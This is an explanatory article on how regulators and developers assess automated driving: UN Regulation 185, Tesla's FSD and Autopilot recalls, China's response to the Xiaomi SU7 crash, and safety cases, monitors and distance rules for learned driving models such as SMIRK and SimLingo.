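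Authorities may also lack the necessary expertise. Officials who used to measure stopping distances will now have to audit a company's organisation, assess its simulator and find any weaknesses in a safety argument that its engineers have spent years on. Some authorities have done parts of this work before. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system in 2021 under Regulation 157, which includes an assessment of the manufacturer's safety documentation. But that system drove in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and a robotaxi in a city needs a much more extensive safety argument.

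Regulation 185 includes a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether it also applied to authorities that receive an approval from another country, and Britain replied that it applied only to those that grant one. A country may therefore have to accept a driverless vehicle because a foreign authority found its safety case convincing, even if it has no one who could check that safety case itself. Manufacturers would have an incentive to apply where the review is quickest. The drafters have listed mutual recognition, along with software updates, for future work.

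Mismatches in the text of Regulation 185 make the assessors' job harder. In September 2026 Britain compared the regulation's requirements with its assessment provisions and found that some requirements had no specific assessment method, while some assessment provisions corresponded to no requirement. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. Until the drafters decide, two authorities could both follow the regulation and still check different things in the same safety case.

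The guidance should help, but it will probably arrive late. GRVA sent it to the Forum for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, by which time the regulation could have been in force for more than a month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GRVA has also set up workshops where authorities and industry can compare how they apply the rules. Canada, France and Japan chaired the first on 15 October 2026, and participants were invited to send in questions. The drafting group scheduled its first session on the next phase of the rules for 7 to 11 December in The Hague, with the safety-case provisions on the agenda (GlobalAutoRegs).

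One open question is whether a supplier of driving software could obtain approval for the software alone, as makers of lamps and tyres can for their products. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency set out the arguments for and against this in October 2026. An authority could assess the system once without repeating the whole assessment for every vehicle that uses it. But braking distance and sensor position depend on the vehicle, which makes the requirements difficult to divide between supplier and manufacturer. The supplier might also withhold information that the manufacturer needs, and after a crash it could be unclear which of them was legally responsible. Britain and the agency suggest a flexible arrangement in which the two companies share the requirements for a safety management system and the software must still be shown to work in a real vehicle.

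## Tesla's recalls and China's rules after the Xiaomi crash

Regulation 185 applies only from level 3 up, so it doesn't cover driver assistance, the only automation most car buyers can get. Tesla has sold two such systems in the United States. Autopilot combines traffic-aware cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane and which Tesla intends mainly for motorways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also drives on city streets. Despite its name, it is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

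Tesla needs no federal approval to release these systems or to change them with an over-the-air update. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis, and it can press the manufacturer for a recall. For software, the remedy is usually another update. China's government, by contrast, restricted what manufacturers could call their systems after a crash killed three students in March 2025, and it continued to tighten its control of updates.

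### Stop signs in code and in a learned model

In October 2020 Tesla released a version of FSD that could roll through an all-way stop, a junction with stop signs on every side, at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to have enabled the function, the junction had to be an all-way stop with a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into it, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

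Tesla had therefore designed the car to break the rule. NHTSA met with the company twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January, 15 months after the release, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. An update in February disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

A year after Tesla disabled it, another recall also involved stop signs. Tesla described the problem as how long the car appeared to stand still at some of them. NHTSA wrote more bluntly in its summary that the car might enter the intersection without stopping completely.

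The rule takes a few lines of hand-written code, which set the target speed at the stop line to zero if a stop sign applies to the car and the car has not yet stopped. The software can still miss a sign behind a branch, but it applies the rule at every sign it detects. Tesla has since moved away from such code. According to its release notes for FSD version 12, an end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of it.

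A network that learns by imitating people also learns their bad habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 recorded drivers at an empty junction, 90 cross the line at 2 m/s and 10 stop. If training minimises the squared difference between the network's speed and theirs, the network learns the average, 1.8 m/s, and the car never stops. The team could count each full stop w times, which changes the average to 180/(90 + 10w). Even with w = 171, the average is 0.1 m/s and the car is still moving. With the same weighting, a network that learns the whole range of behaviour and picks each one in proportion to its weighted frequency would still roll through 5% of the time.

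It is simpler to train only on drivers who come to a full stop. The team then needs enough examples of full stops at night, in rain and among cyclists, and the network will also copy any other habits these drivers may have, such as waiting too long at an empty junction. The team could also penalise rolling stops during training in simulation, or add a runtime monitor that forces the car to stop. But the monitor has to know where the stop line is and whether the sign applies to the car, which an end-to-end network may not provide.

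A stop-sign rule therefore gives a developer good reason to change its training data. Tesla's recall reports don't mention training data, so they can't show whether Tesla changed its own.

### The junction recall and its return

On 25 January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about four FSD behaviours and asked for a recall. According to Michigan Public (2023), the agency had found the problem in tests during its own investigation. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 vehicles. Besides the behaviour at stop signs, it lists driving through some junctions late in a yellow light, adjusting speed poorly where the limit changes, and leaving a turn-only lane to go straight on. Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis and knew of no injuries or deaths, but it recalled the cars.

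Tesla said only that an update would "improve" how the car handled the four situations, whereas in the rolling-stop recall it had named a function and disabled it. It gave no cause and no target, such as a maximum number of errors per 1,000 junctions, so nobody outside the company could tell from the report what would count as fixed.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, in some cases after coming to a complete stop, and collided with another vehicle.

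Another 11 reports describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. NHTSA had asked Tesla to correct the first error in 2023, so the update hadn't eliminated it. About eight times as many vehicles now had FSD, so the update may still have made the error rarer per mile, but nobody had published how far those vehicles drove with FSD on. In December NHTSA requested monthly figures for those miles in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62.

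Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. Correcting a known dangerous junction quickly is useful, but it is little evidence about how FSD behaves at other junctions. The agency has also asked whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene. At level 2, Tesla relies on the driver to catch the system's errors, and the driver can't do that in time if a car waiting at a red light suddenly pulls out.

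### Drivers who had stopped watching

The largest recall concerned drivers' use of Autopilot. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's eventual review of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside crashes that were unrelated, unclear or someone else's fault, as well as those involving FSD. Most of the rest fell into three types, and when NHTSA closed the investigation it had counted 467 crashes of these types, in which 14 people died.

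For 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something in its path, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them. A car at 70 mph covers 156 metres in five seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 129 metres. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided many of these crashes. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the checks were too weak.

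NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where the system would work. In the other systems the agency tested, a driver could adjust the steering and lane keeping would then resume. Tesla's Autosteer resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, leaving the cruise control on. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA studied in detail, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer this way unintentionally. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control.

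Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 vehicles and says the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Tesla again disagreed with the agency's analysis. The recall update made warnings more prominent and checked drivers more strictly just after they engaged Autopilot and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the motorway. It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added a setting that let drivers engage Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting on, turning the wheel too far also switched off cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was less likely to think Autopilot was still steering.

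The update reached nearly every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the total at 2,007,492, or 98.8%. Whether it worked is another matter, and in April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into exactly that. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides them into the same three types:

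| Type of crash | August 2022 to August 2023, before the recall | December 2023 to April 2024, updated cars only |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 68 | 9 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 92 | 6 |
| Driver cancelled the steering, apparently by accident | 56 | 5 |

That is about 17 crashes a month before the recall and four or five afterwards. This large drop is not a reliable measure of the update's effect, because the cars received the update gradually, crash reports can arrive late, and the second count was preliminary. To calculate crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven with and without the update.

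In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the stricter check after engagement. Because a manufacturer can use over-the-air updates to weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it, a regulator has to keep checking a remedy after every car has it.

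Tesla's crash data are incomplete too. The company mostly learns about crashes automatically when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Tesla's published crash rates are typically based on these deployments as well, so they omit most minor crashes.

### Cameras in glare and fog

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software warned of poor visibility only just before impact or not at all.

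The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an improved detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report crashes.

The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asked for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a term the company often uses in measuring performance. In software engineering, a regression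 is a fault that a new version introduces into something that used to work, a constant risk when retraining a network.

Outsiders can't follow much of this exchange. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

An investigation can also lead to corrections without a recall. Electrek describes NHTSA's investigation of Summon, a feature that lets an owner call over a parked car with no one at the wheel. Snow on the cameras had contributed to at least two collisions in car parks. Tesla sent out six updates in 2025, and NHTSA closed the case.

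In June 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. In October, the agency was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

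### The Xiaomi crash and China's response

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling on a motorway in Anhui province with driver assistance engaged. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to the log Xiaomi published three days later, the car was doing 116 km/h when the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. The three university students in the car, its only occupants, all died.

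According to Xiaomi's log, the warning came two to four seconds before the impact. At 116 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking 2.3 seconds before it would otherwise reach the barrier to stop in time. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would need a warning at least 3.8 seconds ahead. About eight minutes earlier, the system had told the driver to hold the wheel. Better driver monitoring might have made the driver more alert, but the car also needed to recognise the closed lane sooner.

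On 16 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in nearly 60 industry representatives. According to a transcript seen by Reuters, it told manufacturers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also told them to stop testing unfinished functions on customers, and to test updates properly and get approval before sending them to cars already on the road. The crash accelerated a tightening of control over updates that the ministry had begun in February.

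Manufacturers quickly renamed their systems. At the Shanghai motor show later that month, they promoted safety and "assisted driving", and Xiaomi also adopted the more modest wording. The American regulator had made the same objection to "Autopilot" a year earlier, but only as a finding in a crash investigation. A new name may make buyers less likely to overestimate a system, but it doesn't help the car detect a barrier in time.

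In September 2025 the ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard for driver assistance. The draft covered systems from simple lane keeping to those that follow a navigation route, and it combined track tests, road tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents. It required the car to monitor whether the driver's hands were on the wheel and eyes on the road. The proposed start date was 1 January 2027, although the dates and tests may change in a final text.

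A manufacturer that expects such a standard has to install an eye-tracking camera before it sells the car, because a software update can't add one. However, if the tests don't include a lane closed by barriers at night, a car could pass them and still crash as the SU7 did.

China also used recalls. In the same month, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations. The remedy was an over-the-air update, as it had been for Tesla.

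### Waiting for harm and waiting for approval

American practice lets a manufacturer correct a fault within weeks, but only after someone has recognised it and the manufacturer has agreed to act. Recognising the fault often takes the longest. The December 2023 recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, and drivers used Autopilot throughout. Requiring effective driver monitoring before release would have addressed the hazard of inattentive drivers earlier, since people's tendency to stop watching reliable automation was already well known and had contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018.

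The same is true of hardware. If Tesla had needed to show how its cars would cope with glare and fog before it dropped radar, it might have found that the cars warned drivers too late. It would then have had to improve the cameras and software or keep the radar. Refitting the millions of cars now on the road would be slow and expensive, so a software remedy is attractive even if it helps in only a third of the crashes. NHTSA has not said that the cars need radar.

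Tests before release are less effective at catching faults that nobody has thought of. No standard would have included the junction in Joppa, and a system that learns from data can fail there while handling thousands of similar junctions correctly. Such faults appear once the cars are on the road, so regulators need complete crash reports and mileage data, and NHTSA has had trouble getting both from Tesla.

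Requiring approval before every update would also delay corrections. If each of the six updates to Summon had needed a month's review before the next could follow, the reviews would have added six months. A regulator could avoid much of this delay by letting manufacturers immediately send updates that only restrict a system, such as by disabling rolling stops or lowering the top speed in fog. It would still review in advance updates that retrain the driving model or let it drive in new conditions.

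## A safety case for an end-to-end driving model

An authority that reviews a retrained driving model needs reason to believe the new version is safe. With hand-written software, the developer can point to a requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. An end-to-end model has no such code, so the developer has to connect the requirement to training data and test results. Published safety cases for two systems, SMIRK and SimLingo, show how far this works. SMIRK is an emergency brake for a simulated car and uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. SimLingo does all the driving in a simulated car, using camera images, and also takes instructions in plain language.

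### Requirements without a specification

Engineers can specify some driving tasks in advance but can judge others only by the result. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser give stopping at a red light as a task that a developer can write down as a rule. Merging depends on what other drivers do, so it is easier to check afterwards whether it went well. The paper links this distinction to how a model learns. Imitation learning copies the behaviour of human drivers, while reinforcement learning rewards good outcomes, whatever behaviour produces them. A model trained this second way might therefore avoid collisions by braking so sharply that the cars behind have to swerve.

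Context makes the rules harder to write. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares a street outside a school, where lessons are ending and a bus is waiting, with a motorway where traffic is queuing in the next lane. The sensors detect similar free space ahead in both places. A careful driver would use that space on the motorway but slow down near the school, unless it was a holiday. A developer could add a rule for school buses, but would then need others for ice-cream vans and football grounds. A learned model may pick up this caution from examples. The safety case then has to show that the training data contained enough such examples, and that the model learned to watch for children and not just for yellow buses.

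The model will also produce an output for scenes unlike anything in its training data, often without any sign that the output is unreliable. Engineers cannot determine what the model does by reading its design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that developers discover the capabilities of large models after training them, and that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in kind as well as degree.

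Retraining also breaks the link between a requirement and its evidence. In a modular system, perception, prediction and planning exchange data through fixed interfaces, so engineers can replace the perception module without rechecking the whole system if the new one still meets its specification. An end-to-end model has no such interfaces, and extra training on cyclists may change how it brakes for traffic cones. Modular systems are losing some of this advantage. Ullrich and colleagues note that prediction and planning increasingly depend on each other, so two modules can each meet their specifications and still produce a bad decision together.

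### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Its six stages together produce 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages and published the result, including the software and 185 GB of images.

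| AMLAS stage | What the developer supplies | SMIRK's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The system's safety requirements, its environment and the share of the requirements that falls to the learned component | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
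| Data | Requirements for the data, separate sets for development and testing, and a record of where they came from | Simulated pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, with children held back for the final test |
| Learning | The trained model, a log of design choices and internal test results | An image-recognition network called YOLOv5, tested on 139,526 images |
| Verification | Tests on data that had no influence on training | 208,884 further images |
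| Deployment | Tests of the whole system in its operational design domain, and a log of its errors | 38 simulated driving scenarios |

The data stage fills much of the role that a specification has in ordinary software. For example, SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians of any size, so its data must include people of different sizes at different distances, and the team tests it separately on children. Within 80 metres, the system found 99.4% of the children. Beyond that distance, which is outside its design domain, it found only 76%, because a distant child occupies few pixels. The team can trace the requirement to the images and the score, but not to anything inside the network.

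ISO/PAS 8800 covers similar topics. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the developer identifies hazards specific to the AI's behaviour, defines the AI component's boundaries and interfaces, and validates the quality and coverage of the training and test data. Once the vehicle is in use, the developer monitors the AI and uses the findings in later versions. A pedestrian detector's boundaries are easy to define, but an end-to-end model is almost the entire driver, so its requirements are nearly as broad as the car's.

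Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, doubt that a developer can justify an end-to-end model by standards alone, since the field lacks validated standards for such models. They also find that AMLAS takes a lot of manual work and doesn't fully deal with systems that keep learning in use. Their template divides the case into requirements, testing and operation, and divides these into 15 steps. For each step, the developer makes claims about six factors, such as staff, tools, methods and data, so even an outline of the case has 90 groups of claims. The template puts the development of the component under requirements, which is an awkward place for training because training determines most of what an end-to-end model does.

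### SMIRK's test results

SMIRK operates in deliberately easy conditions. The simulated car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the network checks the camera image for a person. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it is too unfamiliar. If the detection also passes a few hand-written checks, based on facts such as that pedestrians stay on the ground, the car brakes.

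The anomaly detector is there to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for something that isn't a person. Borg and colleagues considered a missed pedestrian the more severe hazard, but one that the human driver could often still prevent by braking. A driver can do nothing about a car that brakes by itself. They tested the network with and without the anomaly detector on 158,066 images in which any pedestrian was within 80 metres:

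| Result | Network alone | With anomaly detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 | 7% (within 50 metres) |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results |

The monitor removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection it removed. All the extra misses were at close range, and 2,546 of them involved adult men, while only 13 involved women. Readers can see that the monitor made the system worse mainly for adult men only because Borg and colleagues published the figures for each group.

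The sequences matter because a car can recover more easily from missing a pedestrian in one image than from missing the same person repeatedly. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the table of results applies a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, neither version meets every requirement. The network alone produces too many false detections, and the network with the detector has repeated misses in too many sequences. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. One of the two limits is presumably a mistake, and outsiders can spot the discrepancy because the whole case is public.

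The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. This still counted as a pass, because the test required SMIRK only to start braking. In 13 scenarios with objects such as cones and pyramids, SMIRK never braked by mistake.

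Those objects are a weak test of how SMIRK would perform on a real road. The simulator contains only what the developers put in it, so SMIRK never had to distinguish a person from a scarecrow, a statue or a coat on a fence. Its safety case is complete for a small simulated world, and Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. A driverless car would also need a different balance between the two errors, because there would be no driver to brake for a pedestrian the system missed.

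### SimLingo and dangerous instructions

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it interprets images and text and also controls a vehicle. It can describe what it is doing and respond to a passenger's instructions. Those instructions may be unsafe, which is a hazard that SMIRK doesn't have. For example, the car has to refuse if a passenger tells it to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

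In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) began their safety case for SimLingo with a standard hazard analysis. They listed five functions: interpreting the camera images, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving, aligning the model's possible actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then considered how each could fail in nine situations, including crossing a junction, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each dangerous combination of failure and situation, they rated how severe, likely and controllable the harm would be, and they set safety goals for the worst.

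They turned the results into two reusable argument patterns, one to support the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by situation, so "SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions" becomes separate claims about situations such as junctions and overtaking. The developer then looks in the system's documentation and outputs for evidence to support each of the narrowest claims.

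The two patterns are useful together because a model could satisfy either one trivially, by refusing every instruction or by obeying every instruction. A developer therefore has to measure how often the same model obeys dangerous instructions and how often it refuses safe ones. Yu and colleagues don't report either rate in their SimLingo paper. By the rule of three used earlier for fatal crashes, a developer who wanted 95% confidence that the model obeys fewer than 1% of dangerous instructions would need about 300 tests without a failure. Covering all nine situations separately would take about 2,700 tests, and the developer would have to repeat them after retraining the model.

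Even those tests would support only a narrow claim, because the case applies to the CARLA simulator, where SimLingo uses a camera as its sensor and other road users behave randomly. Real road users react to the car, and some deliberately test its limits. Yu and colleagues also base the claim about safe instructions partly on the simulator's scoring, since a car that ignores such instructions may collect penalty points and fail to reach its destination. The scoring is a reason to want this behaviour in a competition, but it is weak support for a safety claim.

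The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, depends on arguments that nobody has yet written. Yu and colleagues plan to add arguments about ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicts between the model's visual and text inputs, and how it handles uncertainty. An ambiguous instruction such as "Pull over here" may mean the kerb beside the car or the lay-by 50 metres ahead. The team also did not rate the risk of instructions that they classed as safe. But an instruction to overtake can be safe when the passenger gives it and become dangerous three seconds later if an oncoming car appears.

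### Monitors and distance rules

If tests can't show that a learned driver is safe enough, the developer can add a safeguard that limits the damage from its errors. Ullrich and colleagues write that an AI component in a driverless vehicle must either make no errors or have a monitor that detects them and intervenes. In their safety-case templates for systems with machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide such a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In a robotaxi, these might check whether there is fog, whether a camera has failed, and whether the planned path leaves the road. The developer also has to justify why the guards are sufficient in combination, since all of them could miss the same hazard.

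A behaviour guard needs a definition of unsafe behaviour that a computer can check. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, proposed one in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

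d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

where v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the car ahead and ρ the response time. The car behind accelerates at up to a and then brakes at b_min or more, and the car ahead brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. If the developer instead assumes that the car ahead can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 32 metres. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, formalises assumptions about what other road users may reasonably be expected to do. The standard makes these assumptions easier for an assessor to examine, but someone still has to judge whether they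 fit local traffic.

Keeping a cautious gap slows the car down. On a busy motorway, other drivers will move into a gap of 40 metres, and the car then has to drop back to restore it. The rule also applies only to what the car has perceived. If the network overlooks a motorcycle, the monitor's calculation leaves it out, and the monitor will approve a path straight through it.

Stopping safely is a separate problem. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, half of whom work at the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, distinguish the fallback that engineers designed from the one a vehicle can achieve in a given scene. They grade both from T0, an uninterrupted takeover by redundant equipment, to T3, no usable fallback. A truck's designed fallback of pulling over reliably onto the hard shoulder might be graded T1. If roadworks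 block the shoulder, the truck may be able to stop only in its lane, which might be T2. That one-grade difference means the developer has to qualify the claim, collect more evidence or keep the truck off such roads. They would base each grade on the lower confidence limit of the measured success rate, so a handful of good tests wouldn't earn a high grade.

### A second driving system

A developer can also install a second system that perceives the road independently. Its value depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that each system misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, and that their errors are unrelated. If either system can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.01% of hazards but brakes without cause in about 2% of harmless scenes. If the car brakes only when both detect a hazard, it misses about 2% of hazards but brakes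 without cause in 0.01% of harmless scenes. SMIRK uses the stricter rule, braking only when its network detects a hazard and its anomaly detector accepts the detection, which is why its results show fewer false detections and more misses.

The calculation also relies on the errors being unrelated. If the second system also misses one in ten of the hazards that the first misses, perhaps because low sun blinds both systems' cameras, then a car that lets either system brake misses 0.1% of hazards, ten times the earlier figure. A safety case that multiplies two small failure rates therefore needs evidence that the systems fail for different reasons. Using different sensors helps, but two networks trained on the same labelled images may still miss the same hazards.

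### Confidence that changes while driving

A safety case written before release can also take account of what happens afterwards. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd et al., 2026) connects such indicators to a numerical degree of belief in each claim. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that recognises traffic cones at roadworks.

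Before release, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. The method divides confidence in the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Belief is the number of successes divided by two more than the number of observations, which gives 2,334/2,442 = 0.956. Disbelief is 0.043, and the small remainder is uncertainty. Herd and colleagues add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not represent the road well.

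While the car drives, a monitor examines ten images at a time. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half the cones within range. If the method only added ten violations to the earlier count, belief would fall from 0.956 to just 0.952, because thousands of earlier observations would outweigh them. The network could then miss a whole row of cones with almost no loss of confidence. Herd and colleagues therefore apply an extra penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief when violations occur. In their simulations, confidence dropped at once and recovered slowly during stretches without violations.

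A fleet operator could respond to such a drop in confidence by taking cars off a route, and engineers could use it to decide which images to collect for retraining. But the simulator has the position of every cone, and a real car would need a map of the roadworks or a second sensor to identify the cones it had missed. The experiment also measures confidence in a claim without testing whether acting on the warning would prevent crashes, or how often it would stop a car that was driving well.

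### What five developers have built

The main developers have made different choices and give different kinds of reasons for them. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model that it trains end to end but that also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate layer in the car checks the paths the model proposes. Waymo links both the explicit outputs and the checking layer to safety validation.

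NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, presented a similar division in January 2026 for driver assistance in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, alongside a conventional software stack that NVIDIA describes as a safety guardrail, and an evaluator decides which of them to trust. Mobileye's design for driverless cars separates the sensors, with one subsystem relying on cameras and another on radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that it can validate each subsystem with far less driving than a single combined system would need. It chose this architecture partly for assurance, to make safety easier to prove, but its argument is weaker if the two subsystems tend to make the same errors.

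Wayve, a British company that licenses its software to carmakers, emphasises that an end-to-end model can adapt to new cities and vehicles without detailed maps. This advantage is mainly commercial, since a supplier with many customers can't afford to rebuild its system for each one. Tesla's reasons for using an end-to-end model are mostly about engineering. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, argued that human preferences in traffic are hard to write as rules, that information gets lost between separate modules, and that a single network benefits more from additional data. He also said the network can produce interpretable outputs, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which help engineers find faults.

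A company may choose a design for assurance reasons, but that doesn't show that a regulation caused the choice. Mobileye published its distance rules nine years before the United Nations adopted its regulation for driverless vehicles, and any company that has to pay for crashes has a motive to add a monitor even without regulation. The level of automation also explains part of the difference between the companies' designs. Tesla's customers and the driver of a CLA have to supervise the car, whereas nobody supervises a Waymo from the driver's seat. But the level of automation doesn't determine the architecture, since NVIDIA added a conventional stack to a supervised system while Tesla, whose customers also supervise the car, gave up most of its hand-written driving code.

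Interpretable outputs can also mislead. SimLingo's commentary could give a cyclist as the reason for slowing when the model is reacting to the brake lights ahead. A developer can test this by removing only the cyclist from a simulated scene. If the car still slows in the same way, the comment was wrong, and an investigator who relied on it after a crash would look for the fault in the wrong place.

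### Whether the constraints make the car safer

Critics argue that monitors and hand-written rules restrict the network, which they consider the more capable driver. Ullrich and colleagues consider fixed "if this, then that" structures inadequate for the variety of real traffic, and Di and colleagues say that control by predefined rules is predictable but struggles in new situations. Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street and a car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. A monitor that forbids crossing the line leaves the car stuck, and perhaps an ambulance behind it. To relax the rule, engineers have to define when crossing is acceptable, which is the kind of judgement they had hoped the network would learn.

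A more fundamental objection is that a monitor just moves the unproven part of the system elsewhere. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, is itself a neural network. It could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away, where a mistake leaves the least time to react. RSS has a similar weakness because its proof covers the distance formula, but the perception system that supplies the formula's inputs must still be shown safe by testing.

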